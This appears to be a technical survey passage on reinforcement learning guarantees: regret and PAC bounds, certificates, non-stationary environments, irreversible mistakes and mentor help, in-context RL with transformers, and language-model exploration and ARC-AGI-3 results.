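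The loss from wrong rewards is easier to bound. If the recorded reward differs from the intended one by at most η per step, the value of any policy changes by at most Hη. The regret bound still holds for the recorded rewards, but the best policy for those rewards can fall short of the best policy for the intended ones by up to 2Hη. With η = 0.1 in the yardstick environment, that is up to 2.4 out of 12 per episode.

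An agent also loses its guarantee if its developers switch off learning before deployment, because a suboptimal frozen policy's regret grows in proportion to K. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that many PAC algorithms stop learning by design once they find a policy within ε of the optimum, so they may fall short by ε/2 in every later episode.

### When the losses occur

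An agent in the yardstick environment could play the worst policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, losing all 12 units of reward each time, and the optimal policy in every other episode. Its regret is 12√K, well below the rate of 186√K. Yet it fails completely in 1,000 of the first million episodes and in another 1,000 of the next three million. Dann and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that a regret bound, even one that holds for all K at once, does not limit the number of bad episodes. If each episode is a patient, an algorithm with optimal regret could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

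Real algorithms do something similar, though less drastically. If the bonus contains log K, where K is the number of episodes so far, the bonus of a neglected action slowly rises until the agent tries it again. So in every state the agent keeps visiting, it tries every action infinitely often.

Low expected regret requires this behaviour. Take a bandit whose arms pay 0.55 and 0.5 on average, and suppose that in 99% of runs the gambler pulls the second arm at most 100 times. In another bandit, the second arm pays 0.6. The same results can occur there, and by the paper's calculation the gambler gives up on the better arm with probability at least 0.99 × 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. In those runs, the gambler loses 0.05 per round forever, so expected regret grows in proportion to K, though very slowly. No algorithm can both keep expected regret sublinear in all such bandits and put a finite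 limit on its mistakes.

The paper's alternative, Uniform-PAC, gives up the guarantee on expected regret. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a loss above ε is at most a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ) for every ε simultaneously. When this bound holds, the agent's policies converge to the optimum, but in the remaining runs the agent may fail permanently.

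The algorithm that achieves this, UBEV, plans much like UCBVI but uses a bonus of order √(log log n/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. A neglected action keeps the same bonus, so the agent can abandon it for good. For stage-dependent transitions, the number of episodes with a loss above ε is at most of order

SAH⁴/ε² × min{1 + εS²A, S}, up to logarithms.

The bound also implies a regret of H²√(SAK) for large K, which is √H above the optimal rate.

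### Certificates for single episodes

Uniform-PAC limits how many bad episodes occur but doesn't predict which ones they will be. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore has the agent issue a certificate before each episode, giving an interval for the expected reward of the policy it is about to play and an upper limit on that policy's shortfall from the optimum.

ORLC, their algorithm for tabular problems, computes both with little extra work. Like EULER, it keeps an upper and a lower estimate, but its lower estimate is for the value of the policy it is about to play. With high probability, the difference between the two estimates therefore bounds that policy's shortfall in every episode. An agent could satisfy the definition trivially by always reporting a bound of H, so the theorem also limits the number of certificates above ε. For stage-independent transitions,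 that limit is SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares the two bounds in the yardstick environment, without constants and logarithms.

| ε | UBEV: episodes with a loss above ε | ORLC: certificates above ε |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 115,000 | 58,000 |
| 1 | 4.1 million | 348,000 |
| 0.1 | 415 million | 3.7 million |

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes that the user deploy the current policy only once its certificate is below a chosen tolerance, and collect more data until then. But a certificate covers the expected reward, so a single episode can still go badly by chance.

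Dann and colleagues tested how certificates respond to a sudden change. In a simulated environment with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, rewards depended on ten observed background features, like those in a patient's medical history. The distribution of these features shifted after 2 million episodes. The agent's losses and certificates both jumped, and their correlation over the run was 0.94. However, the agent could observe the features after the shift, and they determined rewards in the same way as before. If the transition probabilities of a familiar state change, the agent's visit counts for that state remain high, so it will issue small certificates that are wrong.

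### How likely is a very large total?

The certificates do not describe the distribution of total regret. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* studies a version of UCBVI whose squared bonuses grow like K^α. It bounds the probability that regret is at least x, for every x above a baseline of order H³SA(S + K^α)/Δmin. Up to a threshold of about H^(3/2)K^((1+α)/2), this probability is at most about exp(−x²/(H³K)). Beyond the threshold, the bound is about exp(−K^α), which does not depend on x. This is the probability that optimism fails, in which case regret is limited only by HK. If the bonuses grow with the current episode number instead of K, the bound beyond a similar threshold is exp(−(x/H)^α), which keeps falling as x rises.

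These results require the smallest gap, Δmin, to be positive. In the yardstick environment with Δmin = 0.5 and α = ¼, the baseline takes nearly 500 million episodes to drop below the threshold, even if we ignore constants.

### When the environment changes

An agent that averages all its data adapts more slowly the longer it has been learning. Suppose an agent in the Low/High environment has climbed 100,000 times with a success rate of ½ when the rate drops to 0.05. Waiting is now better at every step, but at step 1 the agent will prefer waiting only when its estimated rate falls below 0.125, which takes another 500,000 climbs. The opposite change can be harder to notice, because an agent that has learned to wait gets no evidence from waiting that the success rate has risen.

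Ordinary regret compares the agent with one fixed policy. Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each episode's own environment:

Dynamic regret(K) = Σ [V⋆₁,ₖ(xₖ) − V₁,ₖ(xₖ; πₖ)], where k runs from 1 to K and both values are computed in the environment of episode k.

No algorithm can keep this small if the environment changes without limit. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, therefore assume a variation budget B. For each step, they take the largest change in any mean reward and the largest L1 change in any transition distribution from one episode to the next. The sum of these changes over all steps and episodes must not exceed B. Replacing every transition distribution in the yardstick environment once uses at most 24 units of this budget, because each of the 12 steps contributes an L1 change of at most 2.

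For the lower bound, they divide the run into D segments and give the agent a new hard environment in each, so that nothing it has learned helps in the next. Each segment has K/D episodes and costs about √(H³SAK/D), which adds up to √(H³SAKD). More segments mean more regret, but every switch uses up some of the budget. The hard environments differ only slightly, and one switch costs about √(HSAD/K). The budget therefore allows D = (B²K/(HSA))^(1/3) segments, and the regret is at least of order

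(SAB)^(1/3) × H^(4/3) × K^(2/3).

Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, divides the run into the same number of periods and discards everything it has learned when a new one starts. Within each period, it runs optimistic Q-learning with reference values. For long enough runs, its dynamic regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. In the yardstick environment, H^(1/3) is about 2.3. The table shows these rates for a million episodes, without constants. The corresponding optimal rate in a fixed environment is 0.19 per episode.

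| Budget B | Episodes between restarts | Lower bound per episode | RestartQ-UCB per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,000 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 13,400 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 620 | 7.5 | 17, above the maximum of 12 |

If the environment changes at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to K and the average loss no longer goes to zero. The average loss is proportional to the cube root of the pace, so to halve it, the environment must change eight times more slowly.

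RestartQ-UCB needs B to schedule its restarts. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, removed this requirement with MASTER, which runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm for different lengths of time. Short copies detect large changes quickly, and longer ones detect small changes. Ignoring S, A, H and logarithms, the dynamic regret is the smaller of √(LK) and B^(1/3)K^(2/3) + √K, where L is one more than the number of changes. With nine abrupt changes, the regret is therefore only about √10 ≈ 3.2 times what it is with none. Even an algorithm given L and B in advance cannot improve on these rates.

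Gerogiannis (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proves that MASTER's test for changes never triggers in runs of practical length, so MASTER performs much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound also stays above the largest possible regret until the run is unreasonably long. In simulated bandits with abrupt changes, methods based on statistical change detection consistently did better than MASTER.

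The evidence on scheduled restarts is mixed. In a task with abrupt changes that was designed to make exploration hard, Mao and colleagues found that RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as ε-greedy with restarts. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a significant gap between RestartQ-UCB's theory and its performance, and criticises the algorithm for discarding everything it has learned at each restart, since most environments have structure that an agent could exploit.

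### Mistakes that cannot be undone

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Heaven or Hell" problem to explain why all earlier guarantees needed restrictive assumptions. An agent chooses once between two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to Heaven, where the agent earns 1 per step forever, and the second leads to Hell, where it earns nothing. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first environment and p(T − 1) in the second. Its regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/2 in one of them, so no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both.

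With a reset after every 12 steps, the agent loses at most 11 units of reward in its first episode and then knows which action to take. Without resets, it loses at least 6 million on average over 12 million steps in one of the two environments. Better exploration doesn't help here, although it does avoid the exponential time that random exploration takes on the chain.

Jaksch and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a finite diameter, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Another approach is to define regret relative to the best policy from the agent's current state onwards. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because all its actions are equally good. This kind of regret can therefore vanish even if the agent has already ruined its prospects.

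### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn that an action is fatal without trying it if someone else knows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved a regret bound for environments with traps and no resets by letting the agent occasionally delegate an action to an advisor. The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling with an added rule for when to delegate. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent approaches optimal reward as long as the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But the analysis covers only finitely many possible environments, states and actions, and the user has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular time discount.

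Low average regret is not enough when one mistake can end the run. If each of T steps carries a 1/√T chance of catastrophe, the risk per step goes to zero as T grows, but so does the chance of surviving all T steps, which is about e^(−√T). Over 10,000 steps, a 1% risk per step leaves a survival chance of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore require the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach that of a mentor it can ask for help. They prove that this is impossible in general, because even with a mentor who is always safe, some problems force the agent either to keep asking for help at a constant rate or to cause a catastrophe almost certainly. It becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes.

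The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states. The agent keeps a list of states in which the mentor has shown it what to do. In a new state, it picks a provisional action by a weighted vote over candidate policies. If the list contains no similar state where the mentor took that action, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise, it carries out the provisional action. It also occasionally asks at random and uses the answers to update the weights. The method assumes local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one state works almost as well in a similar state.

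Regret is now measured against the mentor instead of the optimal policy. Both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With one dimension, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to 1% after about 100 million steps. With ten dimensions, that takes about 10⁴⁴ steps, because the mentor has to cover so many more situations. The algorithm also has to measure the similarity of states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues say that it is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

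### Staying close to a safe policy

When no mentor is available, the agent may still have a policy that it knows is safe. Two algorithms, from 2021 and 2024, satisfy safety constraints that the agent doesn't know at first. According to Plaut and colleagues, these algorithms assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, returns to the start periodically and observes the safety cost of its actions.

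"Strictly" means that the known policy's average harm is below the limit. If the limit is 0.10 per episode and the known policy causes 0.05, the agent can spend about 5% of its episodes on an untested policy that might cause harm of up to 1. If the known policy already causes 0.10, the agent can't spend any episodes on the untested policy. This calculation suits harms that average out over many episodes, but a single exploratory episode could still cause a catastrophe.

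A related problem can arise when a user keeps the safe policy in service until the certificate for a new one is small enough. If the safe policy always waits in Low, its episodes provide no data about climbing, so the certificate never shrinks. The user then has to accept exploratory episodes or get the data elsewhere, such as from a simulator.

### Limits of the setting or of the algorithms?

None of this counts against the algorithms. A theorem applies only when its premises hold, and no agent, not even a human, can reliably succeed in Heaven or Hell without prior knowledge. The lower bound for changing environments also applies to every algorithm. But someone deploying an agent needs to know whether giving up a premise weakens the guarantee or removes it.

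The assumption that rewards lie in a known range is easy to relax. Dann and colleagues note that random rewards may be unbounded if their noise has light tails of a known scale. Resets are unnecessary if every state remains reachable, and the diameter then replaces the horizon. A changing environment raises the regret rate from √K to K^(2/3) for a fixed budget B, but with MASTER the agent does not need to know B. Errors in the reward add at most 2Hη to the regret per episode, but the agent cannot estimate η because it sees only the recorded rewards.

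No such bound exists for irreversible mistakes. The two Heaven or Hell environments produce identical data until the agent makes its choice, so the agent can't tell them apart beforehand, however cautious it is or however much it computes. It faces the same difficulty in every episode with the two identical rooms. In both cases the agent needs outside information, from a mentor, a known safe policy, a better sensor or training on related tasks before deployment.

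## Can prior training beat the lower bound in a new setting?

If the hard environments used to prove the lower bound are equally likely, prior training cannot lower an agent's average regret on them. But it can greatly lower regret when new tasks resemble the ones the agent trained on. The best AI models of 2026 learn some unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people do.

In the yardstick's 32 hard environments, each with a different good arm, even an algorithm that has trained on them for years loses at least 4,690 on average over a million episodes. Training helps only if it shows that some arms are more likely than others to be the good one. If the good arm has always been one of the same four, the same calculation with four arms gives a lower bound of about 990.

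More computation cannot replace this knowledge. If a lock has 4,096 equally likely codes and gives no hint after a wrong guess, every agent needs at least 2,048 tries on average, however much it computes between them. When people prefer some codes, an agent that has learned their habits opens most locks sooner, but it takes longer on locks with unpopular codes because it tries those last.

### What a favoured case costs

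Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, worked out how much an algorithm must give up elsewhere to do especially well when one particular arm is best. Take a bandit with M arms, K rounds and average payouts that differ by at most 1. Let Bᵢ be the algorithm's worst-case regret relative to arm i. Up to constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a given list of B's exactly when, for every arm i,

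Bᵢ ≥ Σ K/Bⱼ, where the sum runs over all other arms j,

or Bᵢ has reached K, the largest possible regret. The lists that just satisfy this condition form the Pareto frontier, on which no B can fall unless another rises.

If all arms get equal treatment, each B is √((M − 1)K), or about 5,570 for 32 arms and a million rounds. If one arm gets a lower limit B₁ and the other 31 share a limit, the shared limit is (M − 1)K/B₁:

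| Regret if the favoured arm is best | Regret if another arm is best | Share of the largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| 5,570 | 5,570 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 31,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 310,000 | 31% |
| 31 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

A rough calculation gives the same figures. The gambler has to pull an arm about 1/ε² times to notice that it beats the favoured one by ε. If the favoured arm is in fact better by ε, each of these pulls loses ε, so checking all 31 alternatives loses about 31/ε. If the gambler limits this loss to 100, they can detect only advantages above 0.31. An arm that is better by slightly less can go unnoticed for all million rounds, for a total loss of about 310,000.

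The gambler can also rank the arms instead of favouring only one. If regret for the first arm is limited to 1,000, one ranking on the frontier has a regret of about 4,000 for the second arm and 125,000 for the last.

Favouring an arm can still be sensible. According to the table, limiting one arm's regret to 100 gives lower average regret than treating all arms equally if the chance that another arm is best is below about 1.8%. But the constants in the theorem are loose. If the favoured arm has a regret of 100, the proven bound guarantees only that some other arm has a regret of at least about 3,600.

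The regret is this high because the learner has to explore. Lattimore contrasts bandits with the experts setting, where the learner sees the rewards of all arms in every round. There, regret relative to arm i is of order √(K log(1/ρᵢ)), where ρᵢ is the weight the learner gives that arm in advance. A weight of 99% on one arm gives a regret of about 100 relative to that arm and 2,800 relative to each of the others, compared with 310,000 in the bandit setting.

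*Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a similar trade-off for agents that make an extra observation after each action. In benign environments, the action affects the reward only through this observation, so the agent can learn about the observations instead of the actions. An algorithm can achieve regret R₁ in benign environments and R₂ in general if R₁ × R₂ is at least AK, up to logarithmic factors. With 32 actions, two possible observations and a million rounds, the lowest benign rate is about 1,400, and the corresponding general rate is 22,600. That is four times the general rate achievable by an algorithm that doesn't treat benign environments specially.

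### Networks that learn from their own history

An agent can also learn its preferences from data. In-context reinforcement learning uses a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training. The network takes the states, actions and rewards so far in the new environment as input and outputs the next action, so its behaviour changes as the history grows. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

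Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, one such training method, in 2022. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, recorded its histories and trained a transformer to predict each action from what came before it. Later actions in a history tend to be better than earlier ones, so a network that continues the pattern improves as it goes along.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on optimal actions instead:

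```
Training:
    Repeat many times:
        Draw a task from the training distribution
        Collect a set D of interactions with this task
        Draw a state s and find the task's optimal action a* in s
        Train the network to predict a* from D and s

In a new task:
    D ← empty
    For each episode:
        At each step, draw an action from the network's
            predicted probabilities, given D and the current state
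        Add the episode to D
```

The interactions in D can come from a poor or even a random agent, but the labels a\* require a solution to every training task. If nobody knows the solution, Lee and colleagues suggest running a minimax-optimal algorithm on the task. The developers then do this exploration during training, before the agent meets the new task.

DPT explores without being trained to, because it approximates posterior sampling. Suppose that among the training tasks consistent with the current history, the first arm is best in 70% and the second in 30%. The prediction with the lowest training error assigns the arms those same probabilities. Sampling an action from this prediction is Thompson sampling with the training tasks as the prior.

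In the 2023 tests on five-armed bandits, DPT explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, including at noise levels absent from its training. When the training bandits shared a hidden linear structure, DPT matched an algorithm designed for that structure, even though its training data came from an algorithm that did not use the structure. Prior training can therefore beat the rate for unstructured problems by teaching the model what the tasks have in common.

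DPT also inherits posterior sampling's weakness and may take a very long time to try an action that rarely worked well in its training tasks.

### What the training data must contain

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, proved when such training works. Let n be the number of recorded histories, each T steps long. Up to logarithms, the trained network's expected total reward differs from that of the algorithm it imitates by at most

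T² × √(R × log N / n).

N measures how many substantially different algorithms the network could represent, so larger networks need more data. R measures how far the recorded histories differ from those the imitated algorithm would produce. Another term appears if no setting of the weights closely reproduces the algorithm.

In Algorithm Distillation, R is 1 because the network imitates the same algorithm that produced the data. With other data, R can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the data come from an agent that chooses at random between two actions, while the imitated algorithm is deterministic. R then doubles at every step and reaches 4,096 after 12 steps, so training needs 4,096 times as many histories. Lin and colleagues suggest adding histories from the imitated algorithm or a similar one. If these make up half the data, R is at most 2.

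They also show that a transformer can carry out UCBVI in a slightly randomised version. It needs 2H + 8 layers, or 32 in the yardstick environment, which is well within the range of current networks. After Algorithm Distillation, its regret, averaged over the training distribution, is at most of order

H²√(SAK) + H³S²A + T² × √(log N / n).

The first two terms are the usual regret bound for UCBVI with the simple bonus, and the third is the regret added by imperfect imitation. With 10,000 episodes in the yardstick environment, it takes about 8 × 10²⁷ training histories to shrink the third term to the size of the first, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem shows that a network can learn to explore systematically, but its guarantee requires far more data than is practical.

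The guarantee also covers only new tasks drawn from the training distribution. Some network matches UCBVI on every possible history, but training determines a network's behaviour only on histories like those in the training data. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their networks generalised poorly to shifted reward distributions and to longer runs. DPT's success at new noise levels is consistent with this, since a different noise level is a fairly mild change.

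More recent agents cover a wider range of tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) scales up DPT and tests it on 46 unseen tasks from ten domains. Given a few expert demonstrations, the agent reached 78% to 102% of the expert's performance in four domains, including driving and building control. The demonstrations remove most of the need to explore, so these scores do not measure the regret of an agent that starts without them.

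### Do language models explore?

Large language models learn mainly from text, but they can also adapt to a history in their input. In an early test, *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) had models of that time play simple bandits described in words. They explored satisfactorily in only one setup, in which GPT-4 was told to reason step by step and given a summary of each arm's results instead of the raw history.

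Newer models still have trouble deciding what to try. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested five models on finding the best option with a limited number of noisy measurements. It divides the gap between the best option and the model's final choice into an exploration loss, from never measuring a better option, and a selection loss, from choosing the wrong one among those measured.

| Model | Value of final choice | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
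|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |

The newer models split the loss differently but chose no better than a model from 2025. The comparison understates the newer models' ability because they ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the prompt did not mention measurement error.

Some of the difficulty comes from prior knowledge. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meaning of the words in a bandit problem biases how language models explore. This bias favors some arms over others, so by Lattimore's theorem it increases regret whenever the words are misleading. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) identifies a separate problem, which is that agents lack curiosity about the environment and therefore ignore what they find while exploring.

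Training can improve exploration directly. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explore an environment before they attempt a task in it. The environments include simulated households, science experiments and a crafting game with hidden recipes. The paper finds that current models explore poorly by default, and that training them to explore also makes them better at the tasks.

The strongest models are much better than the rest at discovering how a world works. *Unsatz* (2026) tested nine agents on 80 simulated worlds without telling them the form of the underlying laws. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and no other agent solved more than 24. Two of the weaker agents used about 90% of their budgets, nearly as much as Astra, but solved only about a third as many worlds. How much the agents explored therefore mattered less than what they tried and concluded. Twenty-six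 worlds remained unsolved, and when the two leaders repeated a world, they got the same outcome only 78% of the time.

### Games without instructions

The clearest comparison with people comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures action efficiency, the number of actions a player needs to solve a game the first time they encounter it. Like regret, this measure reflects both the actions used to explore and the quality of the final policy.

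ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels count for more and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. A score of 100% means matching the baseline on every level, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score at 48%.

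The best verified score was 0.51% when the games came out, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
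| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 still fail almost completely.

Part of the jump from July to September comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model keep notes, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI saw the same effect in July, when retaining the reasoning and compressing long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

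Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 95.35% without changing its weights, though they reran games with scores below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. This suggests that how an agent stores and uses its history can matter as much as its training.

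A 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours has about 10⁴⁹³² possible states, far too many to learn about one at a time. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are nowhere near a uniform sample of all environments of that size. They are deterministic and rely only on basic concepts that people share. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the designers removed or revised games that were too difficult, and that at least two people had to solve each one.

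In such games, computation can replace trials. With the standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, because the model needed fewer actions. More reasoning would not help on the 32 arms. ARC Prize also cautions that the games' closed-ended rules and goals do not represent real-world complexity.

### Does a capable agent need a model of its environment?

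Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules, which it used to track the state and plan. Two theorems suggest that any sufficiently general agent has to learn a model of this kind. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, meaning a model of which variables influence which. Richens and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that pursue many different goals in *General agents contain world models* (2025).

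In these theorems, "regret" instead means how far the agent's final policy falls short of the best policy for that change or goal. It doesn't include reward lost during learning, so an agent that needed a billion episodes to find its policies can have zero regret in this sense.

The 2025 proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an action succeeds with unknown probability p, and the agent can repeat it. We offer the agent two goals, that at most r of the next 100 tries succeed or that more than r do, and it commits to one with its first action. A perfect agent picks the likelier goal, so as r increases, it switches goals near r = 100p. If it switches at 50, p is about ½. When p is ½, even an agent that succeeds only half as often as a perfect one must choose correctly for every r below 48 or above 51, so its choices still determine p to within about 0.03.

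One objection is that few agents are competent at so many goals, including contrived ones like these. An agent with a single goal can succeed without a model. In the Low/High environment, climbing twice and then waiting is optimal for every success rate above 0.25, so an agent that plays this policy perfectly may have no more precise estimate of the rate.

Critics can also object that "contain" is a weak word here. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without planning anything. *General agents contain world models* argues that the network's activations must encode the model because they determine the policy. That does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that researchers can easily extract it.

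The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, which is not true in the case of the two rooms that look the same. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

The theorems do not show how an agent could avoid the lower bound in a new setting. If the transition probabilities differ from those in training, an agent that handles many goals well must have learned the new ones.
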